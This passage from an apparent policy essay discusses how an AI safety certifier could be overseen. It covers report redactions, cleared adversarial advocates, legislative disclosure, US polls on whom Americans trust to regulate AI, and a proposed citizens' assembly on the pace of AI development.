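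Khan would specify in advance what company reports must contain. The developer would file a complete copy with the regulator, and someone other than the developer would settle disputes about what the public may see. OpenAI's blueprint lets the developer redact material for reasons that Khan considers broad enough to cover almost anything, and its yearly audit would not check the redactions. A public version could state what kind of material each redaction removes, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it. Commercial redactions could expire after a year or two because training methods go out of date quickly, but instructions for an attack may stay dangerous for longer.

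Someone outside the agency should still read the complete version. Security-cleared reviewers could do this, but the record of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court suggests that clearance alone isn't enough. The court rules on government applications for secret surveillance, and for decades it usually heard only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 it rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications. The court was less lenient than that figure suggests, because the government often changed or withdrew weak applications first. In 2015 Congress told the court to appoint cleared outsiders to offer another view in important cases.

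An AI certifier could have a cleared advocate whose job was to argue against approving C5. Reactor licensing once relied on similar adversarial hearings, where a plant's opponents could question the applicant's experts. Weinberg thought these hearings were the best available way to handle factual questions that science couldn't answer. He cited the lawyer Harold Green, who objected that the public's representatives usually knew less than the company's. An advocate with access to all of Calder's evidence would reduce that disadvantage.

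Legislators can read secrets but may be unable to act on them. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be angry when they learned how their government was interpreting a surveillance law. He couldn't tell them what he meant, and most people found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. A committee that oversees an AI certifier should therefore have the right to publish its conclusions, including a statement that it disagrees with the certifier, even when the evidence remains secret.

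### Whom Americans trust to decide

Surveys on this subject come from organisations with different interests. They include Verasight, a commercial polling firm (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026); Quinnipiac University (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026); and Navigator Research, a progressive polling project (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Two other surveys come from groups that favour stricter limits on AI, the Future of Life Institute (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025) and the AI Policy Institute (*The AI Safety Majority*). Another comes from Fathom (2025), which promotes licensed private certifiers.

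| Survey | Who answered | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, June 2026 | Who should have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety? | Government 49%, companies 16%, not sure 35% |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,202 US adults, September 2026 | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | Support 86%, oppose 9% |
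| Navigator Research | Americans, October 2026 | Which three of these do you most trust to regulate AI? | Independent experts 48%, a new agency like the FDA 33%, AI companies 21%, an international organisation 21%, none 17% |
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | International scientific bodies, national regulators and independent scientific bodies all ranked above technology companies |
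| AI Policy Institute | US voters, June 2026 | Should the government or companies lead on standards? | Government 62%, companies 24% |
| Fathom | Americans, 2025 | Whom do you trust to govern AI? | Independent experts 56%, technology companies 50%, federal government 35% |

Few Americans want companies to have the final say, but their views of the government are harder to interpret. Verasight found that 80% would let the government block an AI system "found to pose a risk", yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, compared with a global average of 54%. Trust also depends on who is in office. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier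 pattern. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI and 39% trusted neither party with it. After *Slaughter*, a president with that approval rating would control any new licensing agency.

The choices that pollsters offer also affect the results. Independent experts did best in Navigator's survey, but *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* didn't include them as an option. The 2,000 US adults in that study chose from six options: no oversight, a company, their own government, another country's government, a partnership between government and business, or a partnership between several countries. The phrase "independent experts" is also attractive, but it doesn't specify who appoints the experts or whether they can stop anything.

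Many people have no settled opinion. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether a model was safe, the US government or Anthropic, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation. The polls also don't always make people choose between goals they support. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that it is unclear how they rank this against safety.

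These surveys give legislators good grounds for creating a gate that companies don't control. A certifier can't use them to decide whether to approve C5, because no pollster asked how large a risk people would accept or what they would want in return, and because Americans can't consent to a risk on behalf of everyone else.

Public trust in an institution is different from its right to decide. Gallup (2026) found that 9% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in Congress, compared with 20% for large technology companies. Congress still has a better claim than the companies do to decide how much risk is acceptable, because voters can replace its members.

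### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery, who have time to question experts and argue with one another before making recommendations. Polls, by contrast, record what people think before they have studied a subject. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a global assembly that would be independent of both developers and governments.

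Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Each hunter would rather share the stag, but will leave to catch a hare if the others seem likely to desert. Developers and governments would also do better by slowing down together, so they need assurance of each other's cooperation more than force. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators can't provide enough assurance if developers hire them and write the risk thresholds. In their view, every side could believe what the assembly reported.

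Some governments would probably not believe an assembly chosen by lottery, because someone would have to run the lottery in China and the United States and choose the experts who brief the members. The assembly is still only a proposal. Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles for its Claude models, but Lovely points out that companies decide for themselves what to do with such advice.

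Citizens' assemblies have had more influence when a binding decision followed. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66% of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

An assembly on AI could be most useful before any particular model is under review, when members would not know which company their answer would help. They could hear from patients waiting for treatments and from researchers who fear losing control of AI, then recommend how high a chance of catastrophe is acceptable for a given benefit. A legislature could adopt the recommendation as law or explain why it disagreed. The certifier would still have to determine whether C5 was within the limit.
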